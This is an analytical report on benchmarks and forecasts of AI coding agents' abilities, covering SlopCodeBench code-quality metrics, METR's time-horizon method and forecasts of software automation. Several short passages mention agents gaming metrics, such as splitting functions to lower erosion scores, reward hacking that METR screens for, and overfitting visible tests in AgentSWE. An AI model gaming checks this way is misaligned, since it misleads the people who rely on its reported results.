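SlopCodeBench tests the consequences of an agent's design choices by making it extend its own code, rather than relying on opinions of the code's quality. Each of its 36 problems starts from an empty folder and adds requirements over three to eight stages, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets the new requirements and the code it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation. The requirements specify only the program's external behavior, and all the tests are hidden.

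One problem is to build a tool for searching source code over five checkpoints. The first requires support only for Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python throughout the program at the first checkpoint will find it harder to add languages at the second and fifth.

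Orlanski and colleagues count a checkpoint as solved if the program passes every test for it and for all the checkpoints before it. Of the agents they tested, GPT-5.5 solved the most checkpoints, 29 of 196 (14.8%), and none solved a whole problem. By November 2026, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard listed GPT-6 Astra at 16.3%, or 32 checkpoints.

Progress over this period has been very slow, partly because the scoring rule lets one early mistake fail every later checkpoint. But even without the tests from earlier checkpoints, the best score has risen only from 28% to 32%. Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 74% on the core tests alone, which cover the explicit requirements. So the failures are mostly in edge cases that the agent has to infer, and some of those may have more than one sensible answer.

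The benchmark also measures the code directly. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. Each function $f$ gets a mass,

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)},$$

where SLOC is its number of lines and CC is its cyclomatic complexity, roughly one plus the number of places where the code branches. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10.

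Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a CC of 19, and ten small functions, each with 16 lines and a CC of 3. The large function has a mass of 190 and the small ones have a combined mass of 120, so erosion is 190 ÷ 310, or 61%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks. Erosion averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the projects, while verbosity averaged 0.44 for the agents and 0.19 for the projects. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but this comparison is unreliable because a step for an agent is a whole set of new requirements, while a step for a project is the gap between two randomly chosen edits. A single edit also barely changes the average of a large, mature project, whereas the agents'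 programs were small and new.

Anyone can recompute these scores and get the same answer, which avoids disagreement between graders, but agents can game them. If an agent split the 100-line function in the example into two halves with a CC of 10 each, erosion would fall from 61% to zero, whether or not the split made sense. The patterns that count as wasteful are public, so an agent could game that measure too.

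A complete run is affordable. GPT-5.5 cost $296 for all 196 checkpoints, and GPT-6 Astra's record run cost about $760.

### Whether clean code helps an agent

Orlanski and colleagues tried simply telling agents to avoid sloppy code, with a list of bad habits. It worked on the metrics.

| Model | Erosion | Erosion with the instructions | Checkpoints solved | Checkpoints solved with the instructions |
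|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

If erosion made programs harder to extend, the cleaner programs should have done better at later checkpoints. None of the three models solved more, and GPT-5.5 solved 11 fewer. On the leaderboard, the run with the highest erosion, by GPT-6 Sol, has the second-highest solve rate, and the run with the lowest erosion has a much lower one. Perhaps eight checkpoints are too few for bad structure to matter, or the extra instructions distracted the agents from the requirements. The metrics may also penalise things that bother people more than they bother agents.

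In 2025, METR raised the objection to its own work that a maintainer's verdict on style may be the wrong thing to measure if agents do the maintenance. Good documentation and tidy formatting help human maintainers, who forget details, type slowly and are paid by the hour. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds. Replacing bad code may also be cheaper than keeping it clean, now that an agent can rebuild a program like gotree for a few hundred dollars. METR thought this objection was somewhat unlikely to hold, because good structure becomes more useful as projects grow, but it later added that maintainers' own standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code.

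Having agents extend a program can test the objection directly, because a program that agents can't extend is badly designed for agents too. The share of checkpoints where agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. The agents' own messy code could explain these changes, but so could harder requirements later in the problem, or the extra work that larger programs take however well they are written. A cleaner experiment would have the same agent add the same features to two programs that pass the same tests, one tidy and one messy.

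Snorkel AI also lists LibraryDesignBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents design libraries for other agents to use. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a pass rate of 48.9%. Because agents use the libraries, human taste has little effect on the scores, but designs that confuse agents should still score badly.

For the locker company, human taste matters as long as five people have to maintain the database. If agents took over the maintenance, the company could compare two candidate databases by having a third agent add refrigerated compartments to each and comparing what the changes cost. The builders would not be told about the addition in advance.

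## What time-horizon measurements cover

Percentage scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. METR's time horizon instead measures tasks by how long they take people, so a three-second question and an eight-hour project can go on the same chart. But this only works if we know how long each task takes a person and a program can check whether the agent succeeded.

### From human times to a horizon

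Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. It works as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task gives a score instead, the agent has to reach a threshold based on human performance.
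3. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S, is fitted to the agent's results. It gives the chance of success for each task length, with length on a logarithmic scale.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.

The curve has the formula

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms this is the same as $p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^\beta)$. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half.

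For example, METR measured time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to a forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.815, and the formula then gives the rest of the curve.

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
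| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is $h$ divided by $4^{1/\beta}$, or by about 5.5 in this case. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If length alone determined whether a model succeeded, the curve would drop steeply and the two horizons would be almost equal. The curve is shallow because models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the agent after it fails a two-hour task therefore won't reliably help.

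The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. In the new fit, 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

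A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent works on them. The 19 days that one MirrorCode run lasted therefore can't be plotted on METR's chart. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### A suite that a program can score

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 came from HCAST, a varied set of software tasks of between one minute and 30 hours, and the other seven were RE-Bench's eight-hour research problems. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

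| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool that tests trading methods on past data about 30 times as fast, without changing what it does |

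The eight-hour task is real, hard engineering, but the builder never has to decide what the tool should do. The new version's outputs are correct if they match the existing tool's, and timing it shows whether it is fast enough.

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can evaluate. It does this partly to compare people and agents fairly, since both get the same instructions and neither has background knowledge of the project. METR also has to score about 1,000 attempts for each new model. Even with automatic scoring, people check the attempts that look like reward hacking, and an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

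The suite relies on mechanical scoring, so it leaves out work that nobody can score this way, such as building a database from the parcel-locker brief. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards clearly defined tasks. METR largely agrees, and calls its own tasks much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work.

METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Under this rule, gotree's task length is unclear because its commands are largely separate. Rebuilding it may require a much shorter horizon than the weeks Epoch AI estimated for the whole toolkit.

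### Whether messier tasks show a different trend

To test how much the tidiness of their tasks mattered, Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

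Suppose that messiness cuts a model's horizon to a quarter of its length on tidy tasks, and that both horizons double every seven months. The messy horizon is then always 14 months behind the tidy one. Someone forecasting when agents will manage a certain messy job can still use the tidy trend, but should add 14 months to the date it gives.

Even the messiest tasks in the suite had automatic scoring, so the comparison is between tidy tasks and somewhat less tidy ones, and it offers little reassurance about open-ended work. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job. In METR's later study, the measured horizons were much shorter when maintainers graded patches than when tests did.

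Failed runs suggest what makes messy tasks hard. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failures by GPT-4 and 32 by the later o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16, twice as many as GPT-4, although the tasks it failed were also harder. Agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information. An agent building a new database from a short brief would face both problems.

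### The thin upper end

Models soon became too capable for the suite to measure well. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded it to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Half of the original 14 presumably came from RE-Bench. Even the new suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and METR (2026) concluded in a progress report the following month that it would have to build much longer tasks.

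METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* attributes the change to METR's March correction of an error in the regularisation, a setting that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme.

The remaining uncertainty was far larger. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks that the model would complete half the time could therefore take a person anywhere from a long afternoon to more than one and a half working weeks. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because there are few very long tasks, their human times are more often guesses, and the model passes nearly all the other tasks.

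Success on easy tasks provides little information about a model's horizon. If a model passes almost every task under an hour, another 50 such tasks would confirm only that its horizon is above an hour. The estimate depends mostly on tasks the model passes about half the time and tasks that are too hard for it. For Opus 4.6, these were the longest tasks in the suite, so a few lucky or unlucky results could move the estimate by many hours. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because the suite had so few tasks over 12 hours for the model to fail.

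In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Its page then listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the two models that had done best on MirrorCode.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added far longer tasks and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons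 are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. They doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

A work week is well above the old ceiling of 16 hours, so the longer tasks have evidently helped. However, Faisal also reports that most human times in the new suite are estimates. The upper end of the chart therefore compares agents' actual performance with METR's estimates of how long people would take.

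METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Claude Opus 5.5 did reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing an evaluation is more like the parcel-locker brief than most of METR's software tasks are, because many designs could be good and somebody has to judge them. But METR has only a few such tasks, and Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

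### Timing people on projects of months

Paying people to do longer tasks could extend the measurements, but collecting human attempts takes many hours, and many attempts fail. The original study used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours, and still relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded.

If METR wanted three successful attempts at each of 30 tasks lasting one working month (167 hours), and half the attempts failed, as before, it would need 180 attempts. Those would take about 30,000 hours, twelve times the original total, and cost $3 million at an assumed $100 an hour. The cost would be lower if some people gave up early, but month-long tasks probably have a higher failure rate than tasks that take an afternoon. Measuring the next generation of models might also require tasks several times as long.

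People also drop out of longer projects. If 3% of the builders on a six-month project left each week, fewer than half would remain at the end, and they might well be the fastest or the most stubborn. The method averages only successful attempts, so their times would make the task look shorter than it is for most people. This already happens on shorter tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for failed human attempts, and they rose by 28–47%.

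The result also depends heavily on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. That makes sense for a task that takes an afternoon, but a newcomer who spends six months on a database ends up as its leading expert, so neither a newcomer's speed nor an expert's applies to the whole project.

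A further difficulty, which money can't fix, is that the time an open-ended project takes depends on decisions that the brief leaves to the builder. Given the parcel-locker brief, one engineer might spend six weeks on a single-server design with a handful of function calls, while another might spend a year on full SQL and automatic copying between all three servers. Both could be reasonable answers, but their average of several months would describe neither database.

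### Too few tasks, or the wrong ones

A wide interval like the one for Opus 4.6 comes from noise, which more long tasks would reduce. Statistical error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many long tasks might narrow the range from 5.3–66 hours to about 8–28 hours. If the new tasks were again self-contained and automatically scored, the estimate would be more precise but no more informative about the parcel-locker database. The error from testing only such tasks is bias, which confidence intervals calculated from the suite don't include.

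If the human completion times for all tasks are wrong by the same factor, the time horizons are wrong too, but they still double just as fast. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that grows with task length could distort the trend more. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the chart would understate how fast horizons have grown. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

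The bias from the kinds of task measured could also grow if models improve faster on work they can check than on work they can't. Internal figures from two AI companies may indicate how large the difference is. Naam calculates, as summarised by Faisal, that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

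Those ratios probably exaggerate the bias. Naam converted the longer figures from Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so they aren't METR measurements. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. The two sets of task times may also refer to different kinds of workers. If the companies' times are for staff who know the code, and METR's are for newcomers who are 5 to 18 times slower, this alone could explain much of the gap. Finding out how much of the gap remains would require applying both methods to the same tasks, with the same people timing them.

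## How forecasters fill in what benchmarks leave out

The time-horizon trend describes tasks that a program can score. Anyone who uses it to predict when agents will build something like the parcel-locker database must also estimate how much the unscored parts of the job will delay the agents, which no benchmark measures. Some forecasters decline to estimate this delay, while others infer it from related measurements or look at how agents do on real work.

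### Extending only the trends that exist

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI forecast only tasks for which some benchmark already showed progress. It left open how AI would do on other tasks, so it regarded its forecast as a minimum. It assumed that by 2030 companies will train their largest models with about 1,000 times the computing power used in 2025, and that benchmark scores already rising with computing power will keep rising. It forecast that by then AI would at least be able to fix issues, add features and solve difficult but well-defined scientific programming problems on its own.

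Epoch thought this could be too optimistic because benchmarks may not represent the work they stand for, and because developers may tune their models to the benchmarks. It worried less about tuning, because past benchmarks had the same problem and AI still became more capable as scores on them rose.

Epoch called progress on open-ended software difficult to predict and gave no date of its own, but it cited several AI researchers who expected AI to handle substantial implementation work within five years, before it could compete with people on planning and research ideas.

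Part of the forecast minimum was reached early. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 70% when Epoch published its report to 97% a year later, though contamination probably helped. The forecast for open-ended work is cautious and gives no date, so it can't be proven wrong, but the locker company can't use it to plan.

### Adding time for each missing ability

AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, came with forecasts that put numbers on vague goals. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing budget.

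They call one of their methods "benchmarks and gaps". It works as follows:

1. Predict when models will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of eight-hour research problems. A curve fitted to past scores gave 2026.
2. List the abilities that such a model might still lack, and describe a milestone for each. Every milestone includes all the earlier ones.
3. Estimate how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, separate each milestone from the one before.
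4. Add up the months, then allow for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the medians in months.

| What the milestone adds | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
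| Only a vague description of the goal, and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. These totals are rough because the estimates have long upper tails, so their medians don't add up to the median of the total.

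The row about vague goals comes closest to the parcel-locker brief, and the forecasters differ by more months on it than on any other. Lifland's 80% interval runs from 0.8 to 45 months. The calculation behind it starts from the practice of giving a model several attempts and keeping the one with the highest score, which is possible only if the task has a score. Lifland guessed that losing such feedback would set models back by 1 to 18 months, and that this was between 5% and 50% of the way to work that is really hard to evaluate. The setback therefore has to be multiplied by between 2 and 20. But a model that had passed the earlier milestones would already have covered 50–90% of the distance, which leaves 10–50%. Multiplying the geometric middle of each range gives

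$$4.24 \times 6.32 \times 0.224 \approx 6.0\ \text{months}.$$

The forecast gives the second range as 2 to 10, but 5% implies an upper end of 20, and only 20 reproduces the published interval. All three inputs to the calculation are guesses.

Jurkovic's estimate is harder to follow. In one calculation, the full gap was 12 to 24 months, and the earlier milestones already covered about half of it. Another used METR's comparison of messy and tidy tasks, in which success on messy tasks lagged by 15 months for tasks under an hour and 7 months for longer ones. The final figure of 3 months is lower than any of these. Jurkovic thought it plausible that training on easily checked work would carry over to other work, which may account for some of the difference.

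FutureSearch's forecasters expected agents to have more trouble, noting that agents on RE-Bench had checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts had done so about three times. They also expected agents to struggle when people's wishes are unclear and keep changing.

Lifland's May 2025 revision of the model moved its median date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research effort, shifted the date by eight months. None of the listed changes dealt with vague goals. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that benchmarks able to test their milestones didn't exist yet, and there are still none for month-long projects with vague goals.

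### Sorting tasks by how easily an agent can check them

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an estimate that depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* sorts work into three classes:

- Easy-to-verify tasks, such as copying a program that the agent can run.
- Tasks that an AI developer can check when training or testing a model, but that the agent can't easily check while it works.
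- Tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

Greenblatt thinks that performance drops most when the agent can't check its own work, and that whether the developer can check the result afterwards matters much less. This fits the results from FeatureBench, where agents solved far more tasks when they could see the tests.

When work is easy to check, developers can reward a model for correct results during training, and the trained agent can write its own tests and use them to keep improving its program. A bad decision then wastes some time but seldom ruins the project, because a failing test will eventually reveal it.

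Greenblatt had expected the 50% time horizon on easy-to-verify software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite. By March 2026 it looked more like 20 times as long, and Greenblatt thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. Greenblatt put the horizon between a month and several years, counting only tasks that need no ideas beyond those already on the internet and assuming that an agent's budget is about what a person would cost. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model Greenblatt discusses, was about 12 hours. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six work weeks, which is near the bottom of Greenblatt's range. The horizon at 90% success would be only hours or days.

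Some of the evidence comes from Greenblatt's own experiments, two of which were software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. With an hour or two of written guidance and a custom harness, agents did what Greenblatt judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but had bugs and lacked features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. The agents tended to stop too early, and Greenblatt had to remind them of their priorities and tell them to clean up their code.

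On these figures, the agents did between 1% and a third of the estimated work. They kept making progress for a long time, but this doesn't show that they could finish half of all projects that size. Greenblatt also didn't identify the projects, so nobody else can check the estimates.

Agents did much worse on an AI research task, improving something experts had already optimised. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. Their main obstacle was a lack of good ideas, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

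Greenblatt nevertheless raised the estimated chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. The new figure is perhaps 26% under a strict definition, in which removing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. Other evidence behind the change included several models that exceeded Greenblatt's expectations and a large planned increase in computing power.

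Easy-to-verify software is only indirectly linked to AI research. A fast implementation of a precisely described model is easy to verify, but the choice of which model to try and the tuning of a full-scale training run are not, because each check is an expensive experiment. Greenblatt therefore expects the direct benefit to be moderate before something else limits research. Greenblatt's higher probability rests more on what the results suggest about general ability, and on the chance that horizons will grow faster as they get longer. Greenblatt warns that these guesses are unstable, and had shifted towards later dates in the week before publishing.

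### Converting a gap into months

A difference between two time horizons can also be expressed as a delay. If horizons double every $d$ months, a kind of task with a horizon $r$ times shorter is behind by

$$d \times \log_2 r\ \text{months}.$$

Greenblatt uses a doubling time of about 3.5 months, based on METR's measurements for 2025. The older trend was seven months.

| Ratio of horizons | What it describes | Delay at 3.5 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
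|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI companies' own tasks and METR's suite, low estimate | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| 3 | The same, high estimate | 5.5 months | 11 months |
| 4 | METR's suite and easy-to-verify tasks, as Greenblatt had expected | 7 months | 14 months |
| 20 | METR's suite and easy-to-verify tasks, as Greenblatt found | 15 months | 30 months |
| 100 | The same, if the gap is much larger | 23 months | 47 months |

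At the faster rate, METR's suite is therefore about 15 months behind easy-to-verify work. In the first two rows, METR's suite is ahead. Greenblatt estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a third to a half as long as on METR's suite, which puts those tasks another 3.5 to 5.5 months behind. Horizons for copying a known program would then be 40 to 60 times as long as for a typical task at an AI company, a gap of 19 to 21 months.

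At 3.5 months per doubling, the same formula in reverse converts the AI 2027 medians for vague goals into horizons about 1.8 times shorter (Jurkovic), 3.3 times shorter (Lifland) and 37 times shorter (FutureSearch). So the forecasters disagree about how much removing the tests and the detailed instructions matters, from hardly at all to more than anything Greenblatt measured.

All of this assumes that both horizons double at the same rate. Greenblatt doubts that they do, because each doubling may be easier than the last for an agent that can reliably find and fix its own mistakes. In that case the lead of easy-to-verify work will grow, and a delay calculated from today's ratio will be too short.

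### OpenAI's record of its own tasks

A company that uses agents every day can look at how often they succeed instead of extrapolating from a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) breaks down the results by how long each task would take a person.

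| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Serving code seems fairly easy to verify, since its speed and output are measurable, but those tasks may have been longer, or a realistic test may need more of the company's systems than an agent can use freely. Small budgets probably weren't the main problem, since *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day.

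METR's curve can convert these rates into a rough time horizon. If the two groups represent tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, compared with roughly 3.6 months on METR's latest chart. The October curve gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, the same as Naam's figure for OpenAI.

A horizon of 2.2 hours is about 18 times shorter than the work week that METR reports for models such as GPT-6 Astra. That gap is far larger than the factor of 2 or 3 that Greenblatt estimated in the spring, and equals about 15 months of progress at METR's latest rate. As with Naam's figures, much of the gap may come from METR's use of newcomers' times. If OpenAI's times are for its own staff, correcting for newcomers who are 5 times slower would reduce the gap to a factor of 3.6, or about seven months, and correcting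 for newcomers who are 18 times slower would eliminate it.

Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. They presumably pick tasks that suit agents, which raises the success rate, and they probably pick harder ones as agents improve, which makes progress look slower than it is. OpenAI's figures describe real work better than a benchmark does, but the set of tasks behind them may have changed between March and October.

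### What success on checkable work implies

The case for expecting wide progress is that any large project requires an agent to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them, whether or not it has tests. Lifland pointed out that a long project with tests still contains many smaller decisions that no test checks. An agent that copies pkl, for example, can check every output, but the tests don't show it how to arrange 61,000 lines' worth of features. An agent that learns to make such decisions well should also do better on vague briefs.

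Lifland also saw reason for doubt, because benchmark progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly been faster than expected but had affected real work less than the scores suggested. Models might be improving largely by trying many things and keeping what works, which helps little when an agent can't tell what works. Some agents in AgentSWE showed such poor transfer, doing very well on the visible cases and badly on the hidden ones.

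Another explanation, from a reply to Greenblatt, is that these projects are easy to split up. Suppose any number of people could take turns on a project, but each had to leave after a fixed time. To copy an existing program, a newcomer could pick one failing test, run the original to see what should happen, fix the copy and hand it over. A few days each might be enough, even if the whole job took years. By this measure, the horizon for such projects would be days or a week instead of months or years.

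Greenblatt thought that quite likely, but argued that a week would then mean something different. Agents that could only work for a week at a time might still achieve a lot if a company could run enough of them. To keep the measure sensible, Greenblatt suggested limiting the total labour to about 100 times what the project would normally need. The two sides agreed on most of the facts and disagreed mainly about which number best describes them.

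The explanations make different predictions about work that is easy to check but hard to divide. Carlini's compiler project is a small test of them. Checking whether the Linux kernel started was easy, but that wasn't enough, because the agents got in each other's way until they could use GCC to divide the work. The successful copy of pkl, whose parts are also closely connected, is some evidence that easy checking can be enough.

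A new database would also be hard to divide because many of its parts depend on shared rules. Greenblatt also expects software that runs on several machines at once to be harder to build through small improvements, and the locker company wants its database to run on three servers.

Judgement may be a longer-lasting problem. Greenblatt found that agents often made poor choices when the right one wasn't obvious, or considered something good when it wasn't, and that their judgement was improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. In smaller safety research projects, agents managed work that would take a person a day to a few weeks, partly by doing far more low-value work than a person would. Greenblatt suspects that judgement comes mainly from pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and that pretraining advances two to three times more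 slowly than AI as a whole.

If horizons on work that needs judgement also took two to three times as long to double, a 20-fold gap would take 30 to 45 months to close instead of 15. Over a single year, horizons would grow about 11-fold on checkable work but only two- to threefold on work that needs judgement. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured a doubling time for judgement and Greenblatt expected pretraining to advance unusually fast in 2026.

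Pass-or-fail grading can also hide slow progress. A model that meets half of a client's requirements one year and three quarters the next is no use for unsupervised work in either year, so it fails both times. On METR's evaluation-design task, for example, models improved without yet producing a useful design. Forecasters who look only at whether the work is acceptable could be surprised when it suddenly becomes acceptable.

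### Whether a project is a bundle of tasks

Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues against forecasts that treat a large project as many small ones. Its author helped create Writely, which became Google Docs, and later founded Scalyr, whose software searched huge amounts of log data.

Three people built the first version of Writely in about four months, or one person-year. Parts of the work were difficult, but they could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they arose. Scalyr took about 100 person-years over a decade. Engineers couldn't fix faults one at a time across thousands of servers, so they had to review a month of incidents to find one change that would prevent a whole category. When the largest customer left, the company spent months deciding what its real advantage was and then years rebuilding the system around it.

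The author argues that these skills don't develop automatically from practice on smaller projects. Engineers also learn things from each part of a project that affect how they build the next. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, no agent accumulates that knowledge. Written notes can pass on some of it, but only what the agent recognised as worth writing down.

Second Thoughts concludes that software engineering won't be fully automated until AI can lead projects of 100 person-years. That is about 200,000 hours, or about 16 doublings from the two-hour horizon that models had when the essay appeared. AI would reach that horizon around the start of 2035 at seven months per doubling, or in the early 2030s at four months. Horizons have grown quickly since then. Starting from a work week in November 2026, reaching 200,000 hours would take only 12 more doublings, or until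 about mid-2030 at METR's latest rate.

A very demanding standard pushes the forecast date back less than one might think, as long as the trend continues. The essay's stronger point is that the trend comes from self-contained tasks and may not apply to projects that need different skills. Two projects are too few to prove this, especially since Scalyr differed from Writely in much more than size, and some of Scalyr's hardest decisions were about running a company.

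AI research projects may also be shorter than commercial software projects. A reader of the essay who works on language models replied that a typical research project takes three to four months and few take more than nine. If that is right, AI could automate medium-sized research projects by 2028 without being able to build another Scalyr. The locker company's first database is closer to Writely in size, but it must still be suitable in five years, which raises some of Scalyr's problems.

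### How the forecasts have turned out

Recent forecasts of AI progress were mostly too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

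| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult maths problems (Todd's forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems (Todd's forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
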